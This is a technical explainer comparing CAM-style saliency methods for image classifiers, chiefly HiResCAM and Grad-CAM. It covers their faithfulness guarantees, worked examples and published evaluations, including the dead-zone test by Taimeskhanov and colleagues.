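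Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide, the grid is 7 by 7, and each cell has a receptive field 200 pixels wide. The receptive fields overlap so much that a pixel in the middle of the image can influence all 49 cells, and a pixel in the corner can influence 9. A copyright tag in the corner could therefore raise the activation of a cell over the horse's leg and make the heatmap red there. This probably isn't typical, because pixels near the middle of a receptive field usually have more influence than those at its edge, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

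Blacking out the pixels under a cell does not necessarily set the cell to zero, because the cell still receives input from the surrounding pixels. It also removes part of the input to neighbouring cells. Constants in the earlier layers contribute to the activations too, so even a completely black image may produce values above zero. If someone blacks out a red patch and the score falls by less than the map's value, this does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover changes to pixels.

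Using cells as the unit still has some advantage over using pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a bicycle remains recognisable when any single pixel is missing, but not when a whole wheel is. The importance of a part can't be worked out from the importance of its individual pixels. A late-layer cell responds to larger parts, but their position is less certain.

### A class score is not a decision

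A network that chooses between classes picks the one with the highest score, so a cell that raises every score equally has no effect on the choice. A HiResCAM map of a single class score can't show that the cell has no effect. One alternative is to explain the softmax probability, and Cai derives how the map for the probability relates to the map for the score.

Raising the score of class $m$ raises its probability $p_m$ at a rate of $p_m(1-p_m)$. Raising the score of another class $k$ lowers $p_m$ at a rate of $p_m p_k$. The probabilities of the other classes add up to $1-p_m$, so the chain rule gives

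$$M^{\text{prob}}_{m,i} = p_m \sum_{k \neq m} p_k\,\big(M_{m,i} - M_{k,i}\big)$$

where $M_{m,i}$ and $M_{k,i}$ are the values at cell $i$ in the maps of the two class scores. In words, the map of a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the class's own map and the maps of its rivals. Likely rivals count most. Cai proves this for Grad-CAM at any layer and notes that it also holds for HiResCAM. The formula describes the maps before the ReLU.

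The difference can be dramatic. Let the four-cell network have a second class, "cow", with the same weights as "horse" except for −2 in the bottom right:

$$M_{\text{horse}} = \begin{pmatrix}6 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{cow}} = \begin{pmatrix}6 & 0\\ 0 & -2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{horse}} - M_{\text{cow}} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The horse score is 5 and the cow score is 4, so the network predicts "horse" with a probability of about 73%. The heatmap for the horse score highlights only the top left cell, which did nothing to separate the two classes. The heatmap for the probability highlights only the bottom right cell, which decided the outcome by lowering the cow score more than the horse score.

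Cai prefers not to use the raw class score alone, partly because of a photograph of a cat and a dog. When he asked for the map of "tiger cat" from a ResNet-18, the raw score's heatmap also highlighted the dog, a boxer, while the probability's heatmap did not. He calls the first heatmap incorrect, but each heatmap is faithful to the quantity it explains. He took the raw score's heatmap from the layer just before the pooling, where Grad-CAM gives the exact contributions, so the dog's region did add to the tiger cat score. It presumably added more to the boxer score, which is why it disappears from the probability's heatmap.

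A map of the probability $p_m$ shrinks towards zero as $p_m$ approaches 1, because all the other probabilities approach 0. Cai shows a picture of an axolotl that ResNet-18 classified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the probability's heatmap failed to highlight the animal. The cause is probably limited numerical precision, because in exact arithmetic, rescaling would undo a shrinkage that affects all cells alike. To keep the map from vanishing, Cai explains the sum of the class score and the logarithm of the probability instead. In the horse and cow example, that gives 6 in the top left and about −0.73 in the bottom right, so the bottom right cell, which decided between the classes, would still be dark after the ReLU.

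Networks that detect several things at once usually apply a sigmoid to each score separately. The classes then don't compete, but the constant missing from the map matters more. If the four-cell network had a constant of −6, the horse score would be −1 and the probability about 27%, so the network would classify the image as having no horse. The HiResCAM map would be the same as before, with one cell at full brightness.

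### HiResCAM as an approximate Shapley value

Cai gives HiResCAM and Grad-CAM a common foundation in cooperative game theory. The Shapley value, which dates from 1953, divides the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Imagine that the players join one at a time in random order, and note how much the total rises when each one joins. A player's Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders:

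$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{orders}}\big[\,U(S_i \cup \{i\}) - U(S_i)\,\big]$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of players who joined before player $i$, and $U$ is the total that a set of players achieves together. This rule is the only one that meets four conditions: a player who never adds anything gets nothing, interchangeable players get equal shares, the shares add up to the total gain, and when games are combined, their shares combine in the same way.

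In Cai's version the players are the cells, and $U$ is the network's output when the absent cells are zero. An exact calculation for 49 cells would involve 2⁴⁹ combinations, about 563 trillion. He therefore replaces $U$ with its first-order approximation, the straight-line extension of the output from the actual activations. Under that approximation, cell $i$ adds the same amount no matter who joined before it:

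$$U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S) \approx \sum_f g_{f,i}\,A_{f,i}$$

The average over all orders is therefore the same amount, which is the HiResCAM value. When the head is linear, the straight-line approximation is the function itself, so HiResCAM gives the exact Shapley values.

With deeper heads the approximation can be poor. In the earlier example with the horse's head and legs, either cell alone produces a score of 0, and adding the other raises it to 2. The Shapley values are therefore 1 and 1, whereas HiResCAM gives 0 and 2. Cai also proposes a second-order version, ShapleyCAM, which takes the output's curvature into account. It wouldn't help here, because a ReLU head is piecewise linear and has no curvature within each piece. It makes a difference in Cai's case because the output he explains includes a softmax, which is curved.

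Shapley values also depend on a baseline. Sarpong and Commey describe several ways to define an input's absence, such as replacing it with a fixed value or averaging over its likely values given the other inputs, and these generally lead to different Shapley values. Cells with overlapping receptive fields are strongly related, so setting one cell to zero but not its neighbours may create a grid that no photograph would produce.

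In Cai's account, Grad-CAM lacks the Shapley property but keeps more of the feature maps' content. Cai argues that gradients may be noisy or close to zero in deep networks, while feature maps are more dependable because they preserve the image's spatial structure. Averaging the gradient over a channel leaves the feature map's pattern intact.

This argument fails for a linear head, because each gradient there is a weight, which is the same for every image and has no noise to average away. Training may have left some weights with odd values, but the network multiplies the activations by those values, so a faithful map must do the same. Averaging preserves the pattern that the filters detected in the image, whether or not the head used it.

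The argument is stronger for deeper heads and earlier layers, where a tiny change to the image can switch a ReLU unit on or off and make the gradient jump. Averaging over cells smooths out such jumps. Averaging makes sense if the later layers treat all positions in much the same way, because the gradients at different cells are then something like repeated measurements of one quantity. If they treat positions differently, the average mixes real differences with the noise. A more direct remedy would be to average the gradient at each cell over slightly altered copies of the image, much as the SmoothGrad method does with whole maps. In Cai's own benchmark, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM scores better on every network and measure, so it doesn't settle whether averaging is better.

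## What happens when the region the model used is known?

To grade a saliency map, researchers need to know which parts of the image the network used, so some have built networks for which they know this in advance. One way is to give the network a linear head, because each cell's contribution to the score then shows how much the network used that cell. Another is to cut every connection between part of the image and the output, so any highlight on that part must be an error. In both kinds of network, Grad-CAM highlights places that had no effect on the score, but HiResCAM doesn't. However, people who compare the two maps by eye tend to prefer Grad-CAM's.

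### Twenty kinds of object and a linear head

Draelos and Carin compared the methods on PASCAL VOC 2012. They used a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 with convolutional layers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and gave each network a linear head. They trained both networks on 7,087 PASCAL VOC photographs, using only whole-image labels, and made heatmaps for 1,449 others.

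HiResCAM's distances from the true contributions are zero by construction. Grad-CAM's were largest for airplanes, at 3.03 in the ResNet and 2.80 in the DenseNet, and among the smallest for sofas and potted plants, at 0.63 to 0.71. It is hard to tell how serious these errors are because Draelos and Carin give no distance to compare them with, such as the distance between two unrelated maps. If they measured the distances before rescaling the maps, a large distance may partly reflect a large class score.

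Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlapped the object better than HiResCAM's. Their mean IoU was 31.8% against 29.1% in the ResNet, and 29.4% against 28.9% in the DenseNet. Draelos and Carin picked the best threshold separately for each method, network and kind of object, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain the gap. But in the DenseNet, HiResCAM had the higher IoU for 9 of the 20 kinds, including birds (31.4% against 25.4%). Distance and overlap also have little to do with each other. In the ResNet, sofas had the smallest distance but the largest gap in IoU, 36.3% for Grad-CAM against 28.3% for HiResCAM.

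Draelos and Carin also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare 250 pairs of ResNet maps. Each pair showed the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for the same image side by side, in random order and without naming the methods. Five workers judged each pair on which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. In total, 42 people gave 3,750 answers. They chose Grad-CAM's map more often than HiResCAM's as smoother or rounder for all 20 kinds of object, as more focused for 18 and as bigger for 16. For sofas, 80% of the answers about focus chose Grad-CAM's map and 13% chose HiResCAM's.

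### Why the less faithful map looks better

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single weight, so the map keeps the shape of whatever its filter detected. If a feature map is active over an entire dog, Grad-CAM highlights the entire dog, even if the classification head used only the face.

Suppose a grid has 12 cells and a dog covers 6 of them. One channel has an activation of 2 at each of the dog's cells and 0 elsewhere. The classification head has a weight of 3 at the two cells over the dog's face and 0 at the other ten, so the score is 12 and all of it comes from the face. HiResCAM gives 6 to each of the two face cells and 0 to everything else. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 0.5 and gives 1 to all six dog cells, which appear at full brightness after rescaling. Against the dog's outline, HiResCAM's map has an IoU of 2/6, or 0.33, and Grad-CAM's has an IoU of 1. A person would probably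 also prefer Grad-CAM's map, because it shows the whole dog.

In a real network many channels overlap, and the result also depends on which of them dominate. Draelos and Carin traced the calculation for one photograph through the ResNet's 512 channels. Ten of the twelve channels that added most to each map were the same for both methods. Grad-CAM put more emphasis on some feature maps that happened to cover more of the object. They suggest this as a possible cause, but they traced only one image.

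Potted plants were an exception to the rule about size. Workers judged HiResCAM's highlight bigger in 68% of the answers and Grad-CAM's in 22%. In one example from Draelos and Carin, Grad-CAM's map covers only the plant, while HiResCAM's map also covers other parts of the picture that raised the score. An auditor with only the Grad-CAM map would conclude that the network had recognised the plant, and would miss its dependence on the surroundings, which an audit is supposed to find.

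Draelos and Carin conclude that Grad-CAM may be the better starting point for outlining objects and HiResCAM the better one for understanding a model. That seems right for networks with linear heads. A critic could still object that the distances measure Grad-CAM against HiResCAM's own formula, so they should persuade only readers who accept contributions as the right answer.

### A network cut off from the bottom of the image

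Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, ran a test that avoids this objection. They took VGG16, a CNN with three fully connected layers in its head, and removed its last downsampling step, which left final feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they zeroed every weight attached to the bottom nine rows of cells and kept those weights at zero throughout training, so only the top five rows could affect the output.

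The cut removes a smaller share of the image than of the grid, because the receptive fields of the top five rows extend well below those rows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced the connections back through the convolutional layers and found that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not influence the output. They call this strip the dead zone. The network still learned to classify ImageNet photographs reasonably well. Its top prediction was correct for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the cut.

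They then made two test sets, both with one image for each of 100 kinds of animal. Each image in the first set, STACK-MIX, joins the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another photograph of the same kind of animal. The join is visible and looks unnatural, so they made the second set, STACK-GEN, with an image generator. They prompted it for photographs of one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind, and cropped the results so that the lower animal was mostly in the dead zone.

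Their measure is

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \text{map values in the dead zone}\rVert_2}{\lVert \text{all map values}\rVert_2}$$

where the double bars stand for squaring the values, adding them up and taking the square root. A lower value is better, and anything above zero is an error. This ratio is easy to misread as a percentage of the heatmap. An evenly lit map would score √(54/224), or 49 on the scale of 0 to 100 in the table, although the strip is only 24% of the image.

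| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Grad-CAM's 22.7 is an average over images, with a standard deviation of 13.4. Squaring the ratio gives the strip's share of the map's squared brightness, which was roughly 7% for Grad-CAM. That is well below the 24% for an evenly lit map, so the Grad-CAM map was still brighter in the part of the image that the network could use. Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than an evenly lit map.

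Every method in the table except HiResCAM gives each channel a single weight and applies it to the whole feature map. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients, so gradients can't be the cause of the fault.

For Grad-CAM, a short calculation shows that the cut leaves no trace in the channel weights. The gradient is zero at all cells in the bottom nine rows, so the average over the whole grid is

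$$\alpha_f = \frac{5}{14}\,\bar g_f$$

where $\bar g_f$ is the channel's average gradient over the top five rows. The factor 5/14 is the same for every channel, and rescaling the finished map removes it. Grad-CAM therefore draws the same heatmap as it would if the nine disconnected rows had the average gradient of the connected ones. Enlarging the map can't be to blame for the highlights either, since the connected cells lie over the top 80 pixel rows and the dead zone starts at row 171.

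HiResCAM's zeros were guaranteed, since it gives zero to any disconnected cell, whatever the head. The other methods' results are informative because they show that the errors persist in a trained network that classifies photographs fairly well. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a version of the result for untrained networks. But the test images are deliberately hard, with an animal of the right kind placed where a map shouldn't highlight anything. The figures would probably be lower on ordinary photographs, where that strip often contains grass or floor. Ordinary networks also rarely ignore nine rows of cells completely.

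### The dark band in HiResCAM's maps

The same experiment also counted against HiResCAM. Its maps were blank from pixel row 89 downwards, which is 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% had no influence. HiResCAM therefore never highlighted rows 89 to 170, or 37% of the image, even though the network could use them.

This happens because a cell can respond to pixels outside the patch where the heatmap shows it. Cells in the fifth row can respond to an animal's legs in the middle of the picture, but the software shows their contribution at the cells' own position, nearer the top. Someone looking at the heatmap would conclude that the network had not used the legs.

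Grad-CAM highlights the band, but the cells it brightens there are disconnected, so the highlight can correctly show the pixels the network used only by luck. The band may also have influenced the network's output less than its size suggests, because it lies towards the edge of the connected cells' receptive fields.

The measure doesn't count omissions. A method that highlighted a single pixel in the top left corner of every image would score a perfect 0.0, just like HiResCAM. The table shows only which methods highlight things they shouldn't, so detecting omissions requires another test.

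### Two photographs of the same class

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found Grad-CAM's fault independently with a different construction. They arranged four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, with two of the same class in the top left and bottom right and photographs of other classes in the remaining quarters. They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each quarter its own head. When they made a map for the class in the top left, only the top left photograph could have affected the score. They called this DiFull, for "fully disconnected", and used it to make 2,000 maps per method for each of their main networks, VGG19 and ResNet-152.

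Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the class. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient at the last layer highlighted nothing in the disconnected photographs, apart from some blur at the borders when the software enlarged the map. This is HiResCAM's formula, which Rao and colleagues call DetGrad-CAM. Their result therefore supports Draelos and Carin's criticism, using different networks from the ones Draelos and Carin tested.

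The ResNet-152 case can be worked out exactly. Let each quarter have $K$ cells, so the whole grid has $4K$. The head for the top left quarter averages only the cells in that quarter, so the gradient is $w_{m,f}/K$ there and zero elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages over the whole grid and gets $\alpha_f = w_{m,f}/4K$. The maps are then

$$M^{\text{Grad-CAM}}_i = \frac{1}{4K}\sum_f w_{m,f}A_{f,i}\ \text{ at every cell}, \qquad M^{\text{HiResCAM}}_i = \begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{K}\displaystyle\sum_f w_{m,f}A_{f,i} & \text{top left}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

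Within the top left quarter, the maps differ only by a factor of four. Outside it, Grad-CAM gives every cell the value it would have if one pooled head covered the whole grid. The second photograph of the class lights up because it activates the same channels, while photographs of unrelated classes mostly stay dark. The test needs the repeated class because, with four different classes, Grad-CAM's map would have been mostly dark outside the top left quarter and would have wrongly appeared to reflect the disconnection.

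Cutting the connections also makes the test fairer. In an older version of the grid test, one head covers all four photographs, and any highlight outside the correct quarter counts as an error. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. By covering parts of the grid, they found that the second dog affected the score for the first in the older version but not in the disconnected one. The older test would therefore have penalized a map for correctly highlighting the second dog.

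In that older test, Grad-CAM and the cell-by-cell formula scored about equally well at the last layer. For ResNet-152 the scores had to match, because the pooled head makes the two maps identical. Grad-CAM's fault appears only when the head treats cells differently.

### A more recent test with geometric shapes

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) used images designed to make the relevant region known, without changing the network. The images showed filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background couldn't help a network tell them apart. Networks still reached about 99% accuracy on scenes that weren't in the training data, so they must have used the shapes.

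This setting is more natural than a network with severed connections, but the region the network used is less certain. Domeniconi and colleagues treat the whole shape as the correct region, but a network might recognise a triangle by one corner. A faithful map would then score lower for highlighting only that corner.

Their comparison covers ten methods but leaves out both plain Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. LayerCAM is the closest of the ten to HiResCAM. It also multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell, but first sets negative gradients to zero. Bhavikatti and Stamp's malware study, also from 2026, includes both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM but can't distinguish them, because the pooling after the model's feature maps makes the two heatmaps equal.

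### The wrong organ on a chest CT scan

Draelos and Carin also show two medical examples, both of lung abnormalities. They use AxialNet, a CNN for three-dimensional CT scans, and RAD-ChestCT, a collection of 36,316 chest scans labeled for 83 abnormalities. For the same network and scans, HiResCAM highlights the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlights the heart and chest wall.

The proof about linear heads is a good reason to trust HiResCAM over Grad-CAM here, if AxialNet's head is linear. The fact that lung disease is in the lungs is a weaker reason, because heart failure can cause fluid in the lungs, and a network could therefore learn to predict a lung finding from an enlarged heart. Two chosen examples can't show how often Grad-CAM highlights the wrong organ. A direct test would be to alter the heart in the scan and check whether the score for the lung finding changes.

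This kind of mistake could mislead the people who build a network as well as those who use it. AxialNet's developers added a training penalty to discourage the network from using evidence outside the organs where an abnormality can occur. They worked out the permitted organs automatically from radiology reports and organ outlines, and report that the penalty improved organ localisation by 33%. If they had checked such a network with Grad-CAM and seen the heart highlighted for a lung abnormality, they might have dropped a penalty that was working.

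## How do other saliency methods differ, and which step costs them faithfulness?

HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and sums the products across channels. Most other saliency methods change one step of this. Some propagate the gradient back to the pixels, some modify it during backpropagation, and some replace it with one number per channel. The last change is the one that makes maps highlight cells with no connection to the output, but the others have drawbacks too.

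### Gradients at the pixels

The plain gradient map gives each pixel the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel's value $x_p$:

$$M^{\text{gradient}}_p = \frac{\partial s_m}{\partial x_p}$$

The worked example shows what this leaves out if its four numbers are the pixels of a tiny gray image and the linear head is the entire network. The pixels are [[3, 3], [0, 1]] and the weights are [[2, 0], [0, −1]]. The plain gradient map equals the weights, so it is the same for every image.

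Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value:

$$M^{\text{G×I}}_p = x_p\,\frac{\partial s_m}{\partial x_p}$$

The result is [[6, 0], [0, −1]], the same as HiResCAM's. Draelos and Carin point out that Gradient × Input is HiResCAM applied to the image itself. In this one-layer network the values are exact contributions, but a real CNN has dozens of nonlinear layers between the pixels and the score, so the proof for linear heads no longer applies. Multiplying by the pixels also makes the image's own pattern appear in the map, since a pixel with value 0 always gets zero. Draelos and Carin attribute the method's failure in randomisation tests to this step.

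*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) argues that gradients break a rule called sensitivity. As *IS-CAM* (2020) defines the rule, if an image differs from a reference image in one feature and the predictions differ too, that feature must get a nonzero value. Gradients break this rule for the levelling-off function from the discussion of HiResCAM's guarantee, because the gradient there is zero, and multiplying it by the input still gives zero.

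### Why pixel maps look noisy and hardly differ between classes

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant while the same units are active and jumps when a unit switches on or off. A deep network has an enormous number of these linear pieces. Two neighbouring pixels on the same patch of fur reach the output through different filter weights and different combinations of active units, so their gradients can differ in size and even sign. Researchers call these shattered gradients, and Draelos and Carin attribute the white-noise look to them.

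The chain rule shows why the maps of two classes look so alike. With a linear head, the gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial s_m}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{f,i} w_{m,f,i}\,\frac{\partial A_{f,i}}{\partial x_p}$$

Only the weights $w_{m,f,i}$ depend on the class. The other factor, which contains the erratic pattern, is the same for "horse" and "dog", so the maps for the two classes are different mixtures of the same noise, which a person can't easily tell apart. HiResCAM at the last layer doesn't use that factor.

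A plain gradient map is noisy but still faithful, because its values are correct derivatives and show how the model responds to tiny changes. But few people want to know what would happen if one pixel became very slightly brighter.

SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradient over $n$ copies of the image, each with different random noise $\varepsilon_k$ added:

$$M^{\text{Smooth}}_p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial s_m}{\partial x_p}(x+\varepsilon_k)$$

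The map then describes a neighbourhood of images, and its values depend on the size of that neighbourhood. At an input of 1.1, just past the point where the levelling-off function becomes flat, the function's gradient is 0. With noise drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, the input falls below 1 in 40% of the copies, where the gradient is 1, so SmoothGrad gives 0.4. With noise between −0.05 and 0.05, it gives 0. Both values are correct for their neighbourhoods, so anyone who publishes such a map should state the noise level. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025), a survey, describes Smooth Grad-CAM++, which applies a version of this idea to feature maps by averaging whole heatmaps over noisy copies.

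### Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image $x$, then multiplies by the difference between the two:

$$M^{\text{IG}}_p = (x_p - x'_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_m}{\partial x_p}\big(x' + t\,(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

Its main attraction is a property called completeness:

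$$\sum_p M^{\text{IG}}_p = s_m(x) - s_m(x')$$

This follows from the chain rule. At any point on the path, multiplying each pixel's difference by its gradient and summing over the pixels gives the rate at which the score is changing. Adding up that rate along the path gives the total change. Unlike Gradient × Input, the method leaves no remainder from the constants inside the network.

Completeness fixes the total, but the baseline still affects where the values go. In the tiny image, suppose 0 is black and 3 is white. A black baseline has a score of 0, and the map is [[6, 0], [0, −1]], with a total of 5. A white baseline has a score of 6 − 3 = 3, and the map becomes

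$$\begin{pmatrix}(3-3)\times 2 & (3-3)\times 0\\ (0-3)\times 0 & (1-3)\times(-1)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

The total is 2, which is 5 − 3, so this map is also complete. Compared with black, the bright top left pixel raised the score and the bottom right pixel lowered it. Compared with white, the top left pixel matches the baseline, and the bottom right pixel raised the score by being darker. Both maps are correct, but readers need to know the baseline to interpret them.

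A black baseline is a poor choice for a network that recognises black cats by their fur, because a black pixel matches the baseline and gets a score of zero even if the network relied on it. Most images on the path are also dimmed photographs, which may not have appeared in the network's training data, so the average partly reflects its behaviour on unfamiliar input. The method also needs a forward and a backward pass for every step along the path, often dozens or hundreds of steps.

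### Changing the rules of the backward pass

In an ordinary backward pass, a ReLU lets the signal through if the unit was on and blocks it if the unit was off. Guided Backpropagation also blocks every negative signal. If $z$ is the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass and $r_{\text{out}}$ is the signal that arrives from the output side, the rule is

$$r_{\text{in}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{out}} & \text{if } z>0 \text{ and } r_{\text{out}}>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

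The pictures that result are much cleaner than plain gradients, often with crisp outlines. But they are no longer gradients of the class score, and even the sign can be wrong. Take a network with one pixel and two hidden units:

$$s = \max(0,x) - 3\max(0,x)$$

For a positive pixel the score is $-2x$, so brightening the pixel lowers the score and the true gradient is −2. Guided Backpropagation blocks the gradient of −3 from one hidden unit and passes the gradient of 1 from the other, so its map marks the pixel as evidence for the class. If you write the same function with a single hidden unit, $s = -2\max(0,x)$, the method blocks the only gradient and gives 0.

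Two networks with identical outputs therefore get different maps. This breaks implementation invariance, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan propose as a rule alongside sensitivity. HiResCAM breaks it too, as the four-cell network with shifted activations showed, because its maps depend on the inside of a network as well as its output. That seems acceptable for a map meant only to describe a particular layer. Guided Backpropagation has a worse problem, because it discards evidence that the network used. Earlier work cited by Draelos and Carin found that it partly reconstructs the input image, which would explain its crisp outlines.

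Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backpropagation image by an enlarged Grad-CAM map. The result is sharp and differs by class, but it keeps both methods' sources of error, because its fine detail comes from Guided Backpropagation's altered backward pass and its rough location comes from Grad-CAM's averaged gradients.

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which exposed the copyright tag on the horse pictures, each unit $j$ divides its share $R_j$ of the score among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one put in:

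$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two units, and $z_j$ is the total input to unit $j$, including that unit's constant. In practice, a small number $\varepsilon$ keeps $z_j$ away from zero.

Draelos and Carin note that basic LRP equals Gradient × Input except that, at each nonlinear step, LRP uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. In a ReLU network, basic LRP is therefore the same as Gradient × Input, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, and its maps are just as noisy.

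Other versions of LRP use different rules to get cleaner maps. One divides the score in proportion to the positive products only. In the four-cell example, it gives the score of 5 to the top left pixel and nothing to the bottom right. The total is right, but the map shows neither the 6 the network added nor the 1 it subtracted. A reader of an LRP heatmap therefore needs to know which rule produced it.

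### One weight for a whole channel

Many methods that work on feature maps share one form:

$$M_i = \sum_f \beta_f\,A_{f,i}$$

These methods differ only in how they choose the channel weight $\beta_f$. Whatever the weights, two cells with the same activations get the same value, even if the head doesn't use one of them. This is why these methods highlighted the dead zone in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' test.

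Grad-CAM++ comes from Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018), in *Grad-CAM++*. They were concerned that Grad-CAM favors patterns that cover a large area. In their hypothetical example, three feature maps of 80 cells each detect parts of the object at 15, 4 and 2 cells, with an activation and a gradient of 1 at those cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts almost vanish from the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

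$$\beta_f = \sum_i \alpha_{f,i}\,\max(0,g_{f,i}), \qquad \alpha_{f,i} = \frac{1}{2 + g_{f,i}\sum_j A_{f,j}}$$

HiResCAM would also solve the problem in that example, without any new weights. Activation times gradient is 1 at every cell where a pattern was found, so all three parts would be equally bright. The parts faded only because Grad-CAM averaged the gradient over all cells.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, criticise the derivation behind $\alpha$. It has one equation per class but an unknown for every cell and channel, so there are infinitely many solutions. It treats the $\alpha$ values as constants, although they depend on the activations. It also assumes that the output is the exponential of the class score. Multiplying the score by a positive number other than 1 before taking the exponential would be equally legitimate and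 would give a different formula.

In practice, Grad-CAM++ is nearly the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero. Lerma and Lucas computed $\alpha$ in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and found that most values for a sample image lay between about 0.48 and 0.53. The values also clustered around 0.5 for a set of 10,000 images. Rescaling removes a constant factor, so an almost constant $\alpha$ has little effect on the final map.

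They also found a few enormous values, as extreme as −1,398,101, where the denominator was close to zero. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) likewise argues that the ratio can make the map jump when the image or the model changes slightly. Near-zero denominators don't cause this problem after a ReLU, though neither paper mentions this. The activations can't be negative there, so the denominator approaches zero only if the gradient is negative, and the formula then multiplies $\alpha$ by zero. The gradient itself can still jump, which affects HiResCAM too.

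In the four-cell example, only the top left cell has a positive gradient. Its $\alpha$ is 1/(2 + 2×7) = 1/16, so the channel weight is 2/16 = 0.125, and the map is [[0.375, 0.375], [0, 0.125]]. After rescaling, this is the same wrong heatmap as Grad-CAM's.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues showed 13 people with no background in the field the Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps for 250 images and asked which made them trust the model more. Out of 250 points, Grad-CAM++ received about 110, Grad-CAM 56 and "same" 84. But Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM in the dead-zone test. Both results probably occur because, without negative gradients, no channel can darken the map, so the highlight spreads over everything the active channels detected.

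XGrad-CAM, from *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) by Fu, Hu and colleagues, weights each gradient by the cell's share of the channel's total activation:

$$\beta_f = \sum_i \frac{A_{f,i}}{\sum_j A_{f,j}}\,g_{f,i}$$

In the example, the products of gradient and activation sum to 6 − 1 = 5 and the activations sum to 7, so the weight is 5/7, or about 0.714. The map is

$$M^{\text{XGrad-CAM}} \approx \begin{pmatrix}2.14 & 2.14\\ 0 & 0.71\end{pmatrix}$$

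The values sum to 5, the class score. The map values for a channel always sum to that channel's total gradient times activation, which is what Fu and colleagues wanted from their axiom of conservation. But the method spreads this total over the cells in proportion to their activations, so the top right cell, with a weight of zero, gets as much as the top left one. The finished heatmap is again identical to Grad-CAM's. A correct total for each channel is therefore no evidence that the map highlights the right places.

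XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM both multiply activations by gradients at each position, but XGrad-CAM sums these products over the whole channel before drawing the map. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) describes XGrad-CAM as emphasising regions that are both strongly activated and highly influential, which is a fairer description of HiResCAM.

Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM choose the weights without gradients. Ablation-CAM sets one channel at a time to zero and uses the fall in the class score, as a fraction of the original score, as that channel's weight. With a linear head, this fall is the channel's total contribution, so Ablation-CAM and XGrad-CAM start from the same number but divide it by different quantities. In the example, the score falls from 5 to 0, so the weight is 1 and the map equals the activations. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, uses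 it as a mask that dims the image where activations are low, and takes the model's output for the masked image as the weight.

Testing channels by experiment avoids problems with vanishing or erratic gradients, but it is slow. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 channels, so Score-CAM needs 512 forward passes for one heatmap, and a ResNet-50 needs 2,048. Ablation-CAM needs less computation because it reruns only the layers after the feature maps. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts to reduce the computation these methods need, mostly by grouping channels or testing only the most promising ones. It also describes Eigen-CAM, which takes the main pattern across the feature maps and ignores the class. That explains why Eigen-CAM did no better than an evenly lit map in the dead-zone test.

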